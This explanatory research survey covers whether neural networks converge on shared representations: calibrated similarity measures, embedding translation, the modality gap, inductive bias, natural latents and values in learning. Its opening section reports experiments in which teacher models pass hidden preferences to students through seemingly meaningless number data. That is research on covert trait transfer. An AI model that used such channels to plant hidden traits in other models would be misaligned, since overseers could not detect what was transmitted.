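Later work shows that shared starting weights help a great deal but aren't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the relationship between teacher and student in two families of small models. They had to retrain some of the models after discovering that published versions labelled as having different starting weights actually had the same ones. For each condition, the table shows how many students were more likely to name the target animal than every control student, and by how much those students exceeded their matched controls. The controls learned from numbers generated by a model with no added preference.

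| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
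| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every condition produced more of these students than chance would. Transfer was by far the strongest within a single model, which means much of the signal depends on the exact weights. In Pythia, sharing only the starting weights helped more than sharing the data order, but in OLMo it helped less than sharing the training text. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text.

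Part of the signal is simply how often the teacher begins its answers with each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at those frequencies, these kept 40% to 92% of the transfer within Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% within OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across answers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so the form of the signal seems to vary between models.

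The effect can also depend on the system prompt and the training method. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In one setting, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in 19.9% when the prompt called it ChatGPT. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, so LoRA isn't essential, though their result may not hold for larger models with chat training.

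It is also unclear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when a teacher likes owls, its student may learn to like them too, or the concept of an owl may simply become more prominent in the student.

In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, including animal names. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from the training signal, some transfer remained within the same model, but almost none from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. The transfer between those two models therefore seems to have come mostly from ordinary information about animal words. The transfer that remained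 within a single model may depend on its particular weights, though other words related to the animals could also have carried some of it.

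## Whether models trained differently come to share one representation

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different objectives, data and media are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. If this is right, the differences that architecture, training medium and data can produce in networks' representations should shrink as models become more capable.

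The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world. A network that models either well enough would have to represent the world itself, so good vision and language models would come to organise it in the same way.

### Comparing images with captions

Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models trained only on text. For each image and its caption, they listed the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten nearest captions in the language model, then measured the share of items that appeared in both lists. This measure is called mutual nearest neighbours. For example, a lighthouse scores high if the vision model places its photograph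 near photographs of certain piers and cliffs, and the language model places its caption near the captions of those same photographs.

The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of various sizes, some trained on labeled images, some on images alone and some (CLIP) on images with captions. For each pair of models, the researchers compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. They also capped the largest values in each vector because transformers have outlier dimensions.

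The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Better vision models also matched the language models more closely. CLIP matched them most closely, as one would expect from its training on captions, but the match weakened after further training to classify ImageNet photographs.

Even so, the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, so the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Part of it seems to come from details that captions leave out. When the researchers had a language model summarise detailed image descriptions at various lengths, the longer summaries matched the images better.

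They also compared 78 vision models. Models that did well on many of 19 classification tasks had similar representations, while weaker models' representations varied more. However, many of the 78 were trained on artificial images, and one had random weights. Models trained on real photographs probably do better on these tasks, so the strong models may resemble one another because they were trained on similar data, not only because they are capable.

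### Why representations might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. One is that models now learn many tasks at once. A network that only has to tell robins from lighthouses could rely on size alone, but few representations would also let it count birds, judge distances and recognise the weather. Each new task rules out some of the representations that worked for the earlier ones.

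Another factor is capacity. Two small networks may both be unable to represent the best solution and so learn different approximations to it. Larger networks can get closer to the best solution, and therefore to each other, provided there is a single best solution.

A large network could also fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways. Huh and colleagues argue that networks tend to learn simple solutions and that this tendency grows with size, which would narrow the range of solutions that large networks learn. To the extent that this inductive bias causes convergence, convergence reflects how networks learn as well as what the world is like.

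The networks that learned modular addition all gave perfect answers, but their representations had different shapes, so networks can succeed at the same task without sharing one representation. This doesn't contradict Huh and colleagues' argument that models come to share a representation, because they limit it to models that perform well on many tasks.

They also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. The world is a series of events, and each event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. A *contrastive* learner learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. With enough data, the dot product of its vectors for two observations a and b becomes, apart from a constant,

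PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. If each has a probability of 0.1 and they occur together with a probability of 0.04, the ratio is 0.04/0.01 and the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. The pictures of two events occur together exactly as often as the sentences about them, so learners that see only pictures and learners that see only text arrive at the same dot products.

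*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the PMI values are identical in every medium because each event is assumed to correspond to exactly one observation. This does not hold for real media. "A bird landed" fits many photographs, and Huh and colleagues accept that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information two media share therefore limits how closely models trained on them can agree.

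Images and text do share a lot about colour. Huh and colleagues counted how often colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and separately examined language models' representations of 20 colour words. Both produced roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

### How width and depth inflate similarity scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. They tend to have more layers and wider ones, with more numbers in each representation. Both differences raise common similarity scores even when the representations are unrelated.

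To see the effect of width, suppose that two layers respond to n inputs with independent random numbers that have mean 0 and variance 1. One layer has d_x coordinates and the other d_y. CKA depends on the covariance between every coordinate of one layer and every coordinate of the other. The true covariances are all zero, but estimates from a limited number of inputs are slightly off, and the expected square of each estimate is 1/(n − 1). Squares cannot cancel, so the expected total, which Gröger and colleagues call the interaction energy, is

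d_x d_y / (n − 1)

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 coordinates in each layer, a typical estimate is only about 0.03. But there are more than a million estimates, and their squares add up to about 1,025.

CKA divides this total by similar totals for each layer compared with itself. For two unrelated layers of equal width d with random normal values, the score on n inputs is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, such layers would score about 0.16 at a width of 192, 0.5 at 1,024 and 0.89 at 8,192. The models in the image-caption experiment cover about this range of widths.

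Width also inflates the score when two representations are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove this for a simple case with normally distributed values. If the true CKA is 0.25 and the number of inputs stays fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

Mutual nearest neighbours has a much lower baseline. If two representations are unrelated, each of the k neighbours on one list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the other, because the other list contains k of the n − 1 possible items. The expected score is therefore also

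k / (n − 1)

whatever the width of the layers. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01. The score of 0.16 is low in absolute terms but about 16 times what chance would give for a single pair of layers.

Depth matters because researchers often report only the best-matching pair of layers. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs. If each pair had a 5% chance of passing some threshold by luck, and the pairs were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

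1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so comparisons between layers are not independent. The highest similarity score is therefore inflated less than it would be if they were, but the inflation still grows with the number of layer pairs compared. When Gröger and colleagues compared simulated models made of random numbers, the highest CKA score was clearly larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

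### Calibration with shuffled pairs

The formulas assume simple random data, so Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level directly for each comparison. They keep one model's representations in order and shuffle the other's, so that the representation of a lighthouse photograph might be paired with that of a caption about a violin. Each representation keeps its width and internal structure, but any real correspondence between the two disappears. They recompute the score for several hundred shuffles and set a threshold τ that unrelated representations would exceed at most 5% of the time. If s is the original score and the measure has a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

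(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below the threshold. For example, an observed score of 0.20 with a threshold of 0.05 becomes

(0.20 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.158

A perfect score stays at 1. If the same score of 0.20 came from wider models with a threshold of 0.20, it would become 0.

When researchers report the highest score among many layer pairs, the calibration has to account for that selection. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all of a model's layers at once, record the highest score among the shuffled pairs, and derive the threshold from these maxima. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

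They also gave the same random inputs to pairs of unrelated networks with random weights. Raw CKA rose with width, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. But if the inputs were real photographs instead of noise, untrained networks might preserve some of the photographs' structure, and shuffling would not remove the resulting similarity.

### Which trends survive

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the image-caption experiment with 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows the correlation between each measure's score and the language models' capability ranking, where 1 is a perfect upward trend.

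| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that corrects for small samples | The same | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | Positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | Which inputs are close | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | The same, more broadly | 0.79 | 0.79 |
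| CKA restricted to shared neighbours, k = 10 | Similarities between close inputs | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.

The trend persisted for measures of neighbours but weakened greatly for measures that compare all the inputs at once. It may not have vanished completely in linear CKA, where the correlation was 0.45. All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. Vision and language models therefore have some global similarity, but there is little evidence that it increases with capability.

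Gröger and colleagues instead propose an *Aristotelian* hypothesis that networks converge only on which inputs are neighbours. They found no reliable agreement on exactly how far apart close neighbours are. They saw the same pattern when they replaced the images with videos.

Huh and colleagues' main result still holds after the correction, because their main experiment already used mutual nearest neighbours. They had chosen that measure after early tests with CKA showed only a very weak trend. But the result no longer supports the idea that models are converging on one complete geometry, with matching distances as well as matching neighbours.

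### Neighbours and distances at two scales

CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on how similar the inputs in each pair are, while mutual nearest neighbours covers only close inputs and ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by testing each combination.

The *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, allows relations to be compared on a global scale without using exact distances. Each representation's tree has n − 1 links for n inputs, and the score is the share of links that two representations' trees have in common. Two unrelated trees on 1,024 inputs would share about 0.2% of their links.

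They then add a requirement that distances agree. After rescaling each representation's distances, they multiply the contribution of every shared neighbour or link by

exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / t)

where D_X and D_Y are its lengths in the two representations. A smaller t makes the requirement stricter. The table shows how much of the original calibrated score remained on average, along with the weight given to a link whose two lengths differ by 10%.

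| Requirement | Weight for a 10% difference | Neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| t = 1 | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| t = 0.1 | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| t = 0.01 | 0.007% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall, because a stricter requirement gives every mismatch less weight. You et al. therefore emphasize the trend across models more. Without the distance requirement, more capable models agreed more on both neighbours and tree links, even after calibration. As the requirement became stricter, this trend flattened at both scales. They found the same pattern with another distance measure and with videos and text.

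The figures in the table are consistent with distances that typically differ by roughly 10% to 20% between the two models. How close that is depends on how much the distances vary. If most inputs are about equally far apart in both models, the distances could differ little even if they were unrelated.

The evidence for global convergence is also weaker than the name of the measure suggests. The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This probably explains much of the 0.968 rank correlation between the tree scores and the neighbour scores. The remaining links connect separate clusters, and agreement on those would be better evidence of shared global structure. You et al. accept that their tree captures only one form of global structure.

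### Translation between embedding spaces

If two models organise texts in the same way, a program might be able to translate one model's vectors into the other's without seeing both models' vectors for any one text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector for uses such as search.

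The vec2vec method starts with a million vectors from each model, computed from two separate sets of passages. It trains networks to translate both kinds of vector to and from a shared space. Another network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from the target model's real ones, and the translations must be good enough to pass as real. Translating a vector there and back must return nearly the original, and translation must preserve the similarities between passages. The training uses no matched pairs of vectors, so the method can find which vectors correspond only if the two sets have a similar, distinctive shape.

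The researchers tested 20 pairings of five models on groups of 8,192 new passages. They counted a translated vector as correct if the closest vector to it was the target model's own vector for the same passage. Depending on the pairing, between 82% and 100% of translations were correct. Three of the models shared the BERT architecture, and their vectors matched at least 99% of the time without translation. The other pairings are better evidence, because almost none of their vectors matched before translation.

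The translators' success depended on the kind of text. The training and test passages both came from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, the translator for one pair of models with different architectures got only 1% right, even though the average cosine between its translations and the correct vectors was still 0.82. A high cosine is therefore weak evidence of a good translation here, perhaps because the target model's vectors all share a large component.

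Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. Their hypothesis is narrower than that of Huh and colleagues because it covers only models with the same objective and medium, but it is stronger in that it requires a program to find the shared structure without examples of matching texts.

The result is compatible with the finding that distances agree poorly. Vec2vec uses nonlinear networks, which can stretch some regions of a space and compress others. It can therefore translate well between two models' spaces even if their distances differ.

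### The gap between images and text

CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both map their inputs to a shared vector space. It is trained on batches of images and captions to match each image with its own caption, using cosine similarity. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that despite this training, images and captions occupy separate regions of the space. They call this the *modality gap*, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes it as pronounced in many models of this kind.

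Two models' representations can be far apart even when matching items have the same neighbours in both. Suppose three images lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and their captions lie at 100, 101 and 103. Every image is far closer to the other images than to its own caption, but the distances among the images are the same as those among the captions, so both CKA and mutual nearest neighbours would give a perfect score.

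A gap need not prevent successful training either. If the vector c is added to every caption vector y, the dot product with an image x becomes

x · (y + c) = x · y + x · c

Adding the same vector c to every caption vector in CLIP changes an image's dot product with each caption by the same amount, so the image's best match stays the same. A caption's best match also stays the same if all the images have the same dot product with c. This is only approximate because CLIP rescales its vectors to the same length, but closing the gap between image and caption vectors may still do little to reduce the training loss.

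Liang and colleagues trace the gap between image and caption representations to the networks' starting weights. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and networks with different random weights have different cones. Contrastive training then keeps the images and captions apart, at a distance that depends partly on its *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. On this account, the gap comes more from the starting weights and the training objective than from differences between images and captions themselves.

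*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) agrees that the medium doesn't cause the gap, but attributes more of it to contrastive training. In a simulated ideal case without the causes others had proposed, including the separate cones, a gap remained at the end of training. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further explanations, such as too little training, mismatched pairs and problems with the training data. It also cites two studies in which narrowing the gap after training could make a model perform worse.

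Even networks trained together to match images with text put the two in different places. This gap is evidence against the claim that models come to share one representation, if the claim is taken literally. The models could still share the same relations between inputs, which are all that the nearest-neighbour results concern.

### Shared world, shared data or shared learning bias

Models may develop similar representations because they have all learned about the same world, because their training data contain the same distortions, or because similar training leads networks to similar solutions. Separately trained language models, for example, represent numbers with periods of 2, 5 and 10 because they all learned from decimal notation. A similarity score does not distinguish between these causes.

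Using different media doesn't fully solve this problem. People choose what to photograph and write about, and may favour the same subjects in both, such as robins in snow. Huh and colleagues themselves expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less, but still to reflect them.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the reported agreement may come from random or spurious correlations rather than a shared reality. Calibration accounts for random correlations, which would also appear after shuffling, but it can't remove a correlation that is really present in both models' training data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a representation depends on the test inputs as well as the model, so model capacity alone is unlikely to explain agreement. The test inputs may fall into obvious groups, such as ships and birds, that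 almost any competent model would separate.

To distinguish these explanations, researchers could build an artificial world whose true relations they know, and vary the data and the models independently. For example, robins in a simulated garden might be equally common all year, but one set of pictures and descriptions would show them mostly in snow and another mostly in summer. The researchers would train several architectures on each set, some models on pictures and others on text, and then test them all on the same balanced examples, with untrained copies as a baseline.

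If models agree because they learn about the same world, those trained on different records should increasingly agree with one another, and with the true relations in the world, as they become more capable. If they agree because their training data are similar, a vision model and a language model trained on records made in snowy weather should both place robins near snow in their representations, and should agree with each other more than with models trained on records made in summer.

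A test for a shared learning bias would need data that two different arrangements explain equally well. If networks with different architectures still learned the same arrangement, the data couldn't be the reason. Changing the optimiser, the objective or the degree of regularisation one at a time would then show which part of the learning process causes the bias.

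## Whether any representation could be neutral

A "neutral" representation could mean one that owes nothing to inductive bias, one that every learner would arrive at, or one that nobody's values have shaped. A representation can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a distortion that all learners share is the same for everyone but is still a distortion. Calling the part of two models' agreement that comes from the world "neutral" and the rest "bias" therefore leaves unclear which sense is meant.

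### Learning without inductive bias

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner with no inductive bias cannot generalise. For example, suppose a program must learn to recognise photographs of robins from three yes-or-no facts: whether the bird has a red breast, whether there is snow, and whether there is a feeder. These facts distinguish eight kinds of photograph. A rule labels each kind as robin or not robin, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The training data cover five of the eight kinds.

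| Red breast | Snow | Feeder | Robin, according to the data | Rule: "red breast" | Rule: "red breast and snow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Not seen | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | Not seen | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Not seen | Yes | No |

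Eight rules fit the data, one for each way of answering the last three rows. For each of those rows, four rules give "robin" and four give "not a robin", so a learner that gave every rule one vote would get a tie each time. The two rules in the table differ on robins in July, and the five examples don't favour either. The learner needs a preference that doesn't come from these examples to give any answer. Collecting more photographs helps only with the kinds they cover, and with 30 yes-or-no facts there would be over a billion kinds.

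The tie comes from counting every rule equally, so it doesn't mean that all preferences are equally good. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, makes this objection to a well-known "no free lunch" theorem by David Wolpert, according to which all learners do equally well on average over every possible problem. Such an average treats the unseen answers as coin tosses, which nobody can learn to predict. Another version avoids this assumption but proves only that for every learner there is some problem on which it will probably do badly. That rules out a universal learner, but some learners may still do much better than others on the problems that arise in practice.

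A restrictive bias can even come with a guarantee. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no facts, the photographs are a random sample, and one of the rules that the learner considers is perfectly right. A rule that is wrong about more than 10% of photographs will fit m random examples with a probability below 0.9ᵐ. If the learner considers N rules, the chance that any such bad rule fits all the examples is at most

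N × 0.9ᵐ

A learner might consider only rules that require some facts, forbid others and ignore the rest, such as "red breast and no feeder". There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules, and 133 examples bring the chance below 5%. If the learner considers every possible rule, N is 2¹⁰²⁴, and by the same calculation it needs about 6,800 examples, although there are only 1,024 kinds of photograph.

The guarantee depends on the right rule being among those considered. A list of required and forbidden facts, for instance, cannot express "red breast or orange breast". Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, point out that a program with an unsuitable language may be unable to describe a concept and therefore unable to learn it. They propose a program that extends its own language, using several sources of knowledge to suggest additions. Such a program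 still has a bias, because something must determine which additions it tries.

Sterkenburg's example of a well-chosen bias is a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. Its designers reasoned that a detector for a local shape is likely to be useful all over an image, so they made the network use the same weights at every position. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way would preserve all the information but make the designers' assumption false, so the bias works because of a fact about images. Kieval concludes that researchers who apply a generic architecture, with little regard for theories of the subject, lack this reason to trust what the network represents.

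The bias of large modern networks is harder to identify. Classical theory does not explain why they generalise well even though they can express an enormous range of functions. Sterkenburg notes that their bias seems to come from the optimiser as well as the architecture.

### Simplicity depends on vocabulary

Always preferring the simplest rule that fits the evidence still involves choosing a bias, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955. Suppose a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first examined from 2050 onward will be blue.

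Whether a rule stated with "green" is simpler than one stated with "grue" depends on the words one starts with. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or blue and nobody does. It is "bleen" if it is blue and someone examines it before 2050, or green and nobody does. We need a date to define these words, but people who had grown up with them would need a date to define "green", as grue for things examined before 2050 and bleen for the rest. Similarly, Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that the principle that nature is uniform is trivially true, because the future will resemble the past in some respect whatever happens, so it does little to narrow down the possibilities.

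The same holds for networks that learn from strings of digits. Which properties of a number can be read from its last digit depends on the base, so a learner biased toward simple rules about digits will be biased toward different rules about numbers in different notations.

Goodman thought people should still expect green emeralds, because they should trust the predicates that have a longer record of use in prediction. There may also be physical reasons to prefer "green", since an instrument needs a clock to detect grue but not to detect green. These reasons come from history and physics, and cannot be derived from the logical form of the two rules.

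### Similarity depends on weights

Satosi Watanabe made a similar argument about resemblance with his "ugly duckling theorem." If we define a predicate by which birds it is true of, there are 2³, or eight, predicates for two swans and a duckling. One is true of none of them, three are true of a single bird, three are true of a pair, and one is true of all three. Any two of the birds share exactly two predicates, the one true of only that pair and the one true of all three. With n objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. So if every predicate counts equally, two swans are no more alike than a swan and a duckling.

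The two swans come out as the most similar pair, as we would ordinarily judge them, only if some predicates get more weight than others. For example, if the predicate true of just the two swans counts five times as much as each of the others, the swans score 6 and the other pairs score 2.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method for comparing representations, gives more weight to features that explain more of the variance. Giving every feature the same variance would not make the comparison neutral, because the result would depend on what counts as one feature. Replacing "colour" with separate features for red, green and blue, each with the same variance as shape, would triple the influence of colour.

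Watanabe's theorem shows only that logic cannot supply the weights. The choice of weights is still not arbitrary, because weights that group the two swans together, unlike those that group one swan with the duckling, will help someone predict what the birds eat or how large they will grow.

### Recovering the factors behind the data

A learner without labels cannot avoid these choices by looking for the factors that produced the data, such as the size and brightness of an object in a set of images. Researchers call a representation *disentangled* if it separates such factors, for example by giving each its own coordinate. Many hoped that networks could learn disentangled representations without labels, but *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible without inductive biases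 on both the models and the data.

The simplest illustration uses two factors, size a and brightness b, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new quantities:

u = (a + b)/√2

v = (a − b)/√2

Both u and v also have mean 0 and variance 1. The average of their product is half the difference between the averages of a² and b², which is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For quantities built from normal variables in this way, that is enough to make them independent. So u and v have exactly the same distribution as a and b. We can also recover a and b from them, since a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2.

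Any process that generates images from a and b could therefore generate the same images, equally often, from u and v. But u and v are entangled, since changing only the object's size changes both. A learner that sees only the images cannot tell which pair is "size and brightness". The same argument applies to factors with other continuous distributions, by stretching each factor until it is normal, rotating the pair as above, and reversing the stretching.

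An extra assumption can single out one representation. Suppose each pixel is a weighted sum of the factors, and the factors are distributed uniformly between −1 and 1 instead of normally. Then u and v are no longer independent, because u can reach its maximum only when a and b are both 1, which forces v to be 0. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, uses this kind of dependence to recover the factors, apart from their order, sign and scale. A sparse autoencoder relies on a different assumption, that only a few features are active at once. Whether it finds the right features depends on whether that assumption is true of the network.

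Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods and found that they enforced the properties their training objectives encouraged. However, the researchers apparently could not identify the well-disentangled models without some supervision, and greater disentanglement did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree, so even when the factors are known, how well a representation appears to separate them can depend on the measure.

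### Natural latents

All learners need some bias, but they might still come to agree. The claim that capable networks are coming to share one representation resembles *convergent realism*, with networks in place of scientific theories. Convergent realism is the view that the world exists independently of our minds, and that successful scientific theories are approximately true of it and get closer to the truth over time.

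John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to say precisely when different learners should form the same concepts. Their idea concerns a *latent*, which is an unobserved quantity that a learner uses to explain what it observes. Divide the observations into two parts, X and Y. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X and Y are independent for anyone who knows the latent.
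- **Redundancy:** X alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is Y alone.

For example, let X be 1,000 tosses of a bent coin and Y another 1,000 tosses of the same coin. The coin's probability of landing heads is approximately a natural latent. Someone who knows this probability learns nothing about Y from X. If the probability is near 50%, it can also be estimated from either set of tosses with a typical error of about 1.6 percentage points. With only four tosses in each set, the typical error would be about 25 points, so redundancy would fail.

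The two conditions ensure that learners can translate between their concepts. Suppose two learners make the same predictions about X and Y, but one uses a natural latent L and the other uses a natural latent M. Because M is redundant, the second learner can calculate it from X alone, as f(X), or from Y alone, as g(Y), and the two answers always match. Because L mediates between X and Y, f(X) and g(Y) are independent once L is known. Independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so L determines M. By the same argument with the roles swapped, M determines L. Wentworth and Lorell extend the result to latents that meet the conditions only approximately.

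The proof doesn't refer to the learners' architecture, so it is a strong argument for agreement between learners where natural latents exist. But they may not exist for most of the concepts people care about. Which latents are natural also depends on how one divides the observations. If X and Y are the left and right halves of a winter photograph, the season is roughly natural because snow is visible in both halves, but the species of a robin in the left half is not, because the right half doesn't reveal it. If X and Y are two photographs of the same bird, the species is a much better candidate.

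The result also concerns what learners represent, not how they represent it. L and M could represent the same thing with very different geometries, much as the Clock and Pizza networks compute the same sums in different ways. Such agreement is compatible with the finding that vision and language models increasingly share nearest neighbours but not exact distances, though that finding isn't evidence that natural latents are the cause.

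### Choices of scale

Wentworth's standard example is a gas. After a short time, its energy, volume and number of particles carry all the information that any observer, human or alien, could use to predict its motion. One objection is that such summaries depend on choices that physics doesn't determine. For instance, defining the entropy of a gas in classical physics requires dividing the possible positions and velocities of the particles into cells and counting the cells, and the classical theory doesn't specify how large they should be.

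The choice of cell size matters little in this case. With a fixed number of particles, using smaller cells adds the same amount to the entropy of every state, so the differences in entropy between states don't change. Predicting which way a process will go requires only those differences.

A harder problem for convergence is that physics uses different concepts at different scales. A lens designer can treat light as rays, but explaining the coloured bands on a soap bubble requires waves. Physicists can relate the two descriptions mathematically, but a learner whose data never included interference would not need the concept of a wave. It could predict its data very well without moving towards a complete description of light.

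### Whether observation depends on theory

Some philosophers argue that observers with different theories don't share the same evidence. In 1958, Norwood Russell Hanson imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn. Brahe thought that the sun moved around the earth, and Kepler that the earth moved around the sun. Hanson argued that, in an important sense, they would not see the same thing. In 1962, Thomas Kuhn wrote that when a follower of Aristotle looked at a stone swinging on a string, he saw a stone falling with difficulty toward its natural resting place, while Galileo saw a pendulum.

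In Kuhn's account, an Aristotelian and a follower of Galileo watching a stone swing on a string would also measure different things. The Aristotelian would record the stone's weight, how high someone had raised it, and how long it took to come to rest. The follower of Galileo would record the length of the string and the time of each swing. A network trained on the Aristotelian's records could not learn how the time of a swing depends on length, however capable it was, because neither number would be in the data.

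The data used to train today's models depend on which instruments people used and what they chose to record. Most cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see. Combining photographs with satellite images and medical scans gives broader coverage, but people also designed those instruments and chose where to point them. Thomas Nagel's phrase "the view from nowhere" describes the ideal of a picture of the world that depends on no particular standpoint. Nagel thought people can move towards this ideal by stepping back and including their own standpoint in what they describe, but can never fully leave that standpoint behind.

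These arguments make agreement between models weaker evidence for a description that any possible learner would share. The models may agree because they are all learning the human-scale world as people record it. But a network trained only on simulations of atoms might have no representation of robins without disagreeing with the models that do. Refuting convergence would require learners that have good evidence about the same things but form concepts nobody could translate.

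Jerry Fodor replied to Hanson and Kuhn in 1984 that perception is partly insulated from what people believe. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point outwards on one line and inwards on the other. The lines look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. If knowing their lengths can't change how the lines look, then believing a theory of astronomy may not change how the dawn looks either, so Brahe and Kepler could see the same thing and disagree about what it meant.

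Fodor's argument is a good reply to the claim that theories determine everything people see. It doesn't answer the point about records, because two people who see the same swinging stone can still choose to measure different things. It also doesn't show that perception is unbiased, because on Fodor's view perception relies on its own assumptions, which other beliefs cannot correct. People with different theories can agree about how the lines look because they share those assumptions, but they all see the lines wrongly.

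### From induction to values

The remaining sense of "neutral" concerns values. Johnson asks whether even an ideal engineer, free of commercial pressure and personal interests, could build a learning algorithm that involved no social, ethical or political values. Under the *value-free ideal* in science, such values may influence what scientists study, but not what they conclude from the evidence.

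Johnson starts from the fact that evidence alone never determines a conclusion. Scientists need further standards, and defenders of the ideal usually appeal to Kuhn's list: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. These are supposed to be purely *epistemic*, serving only the search for truth. Johnson draws on the philosopher Helen Longino to argue that nobody can separate them cleanly from social values.

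One reason is that scientists have to justify their choice of standards. Consistency with accepted theories favours existing views, including any that have supported the oppression of women, while a preference for novelty favours departing from them, so choosing between these standards can be political. Another reason is that a standard's effect depends on the society where people apply it. Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992. The trials didn't account for average differences in metabolism between women and men, so the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the appropriate dose, and many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson sees this as a preference for simplicity, with men taken as the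 standard case.

The example is less decisive than it looks, because a critic could object that the trials' conclusions about women were wrong without appealing to social values. Those values may help explain why nobody checked.

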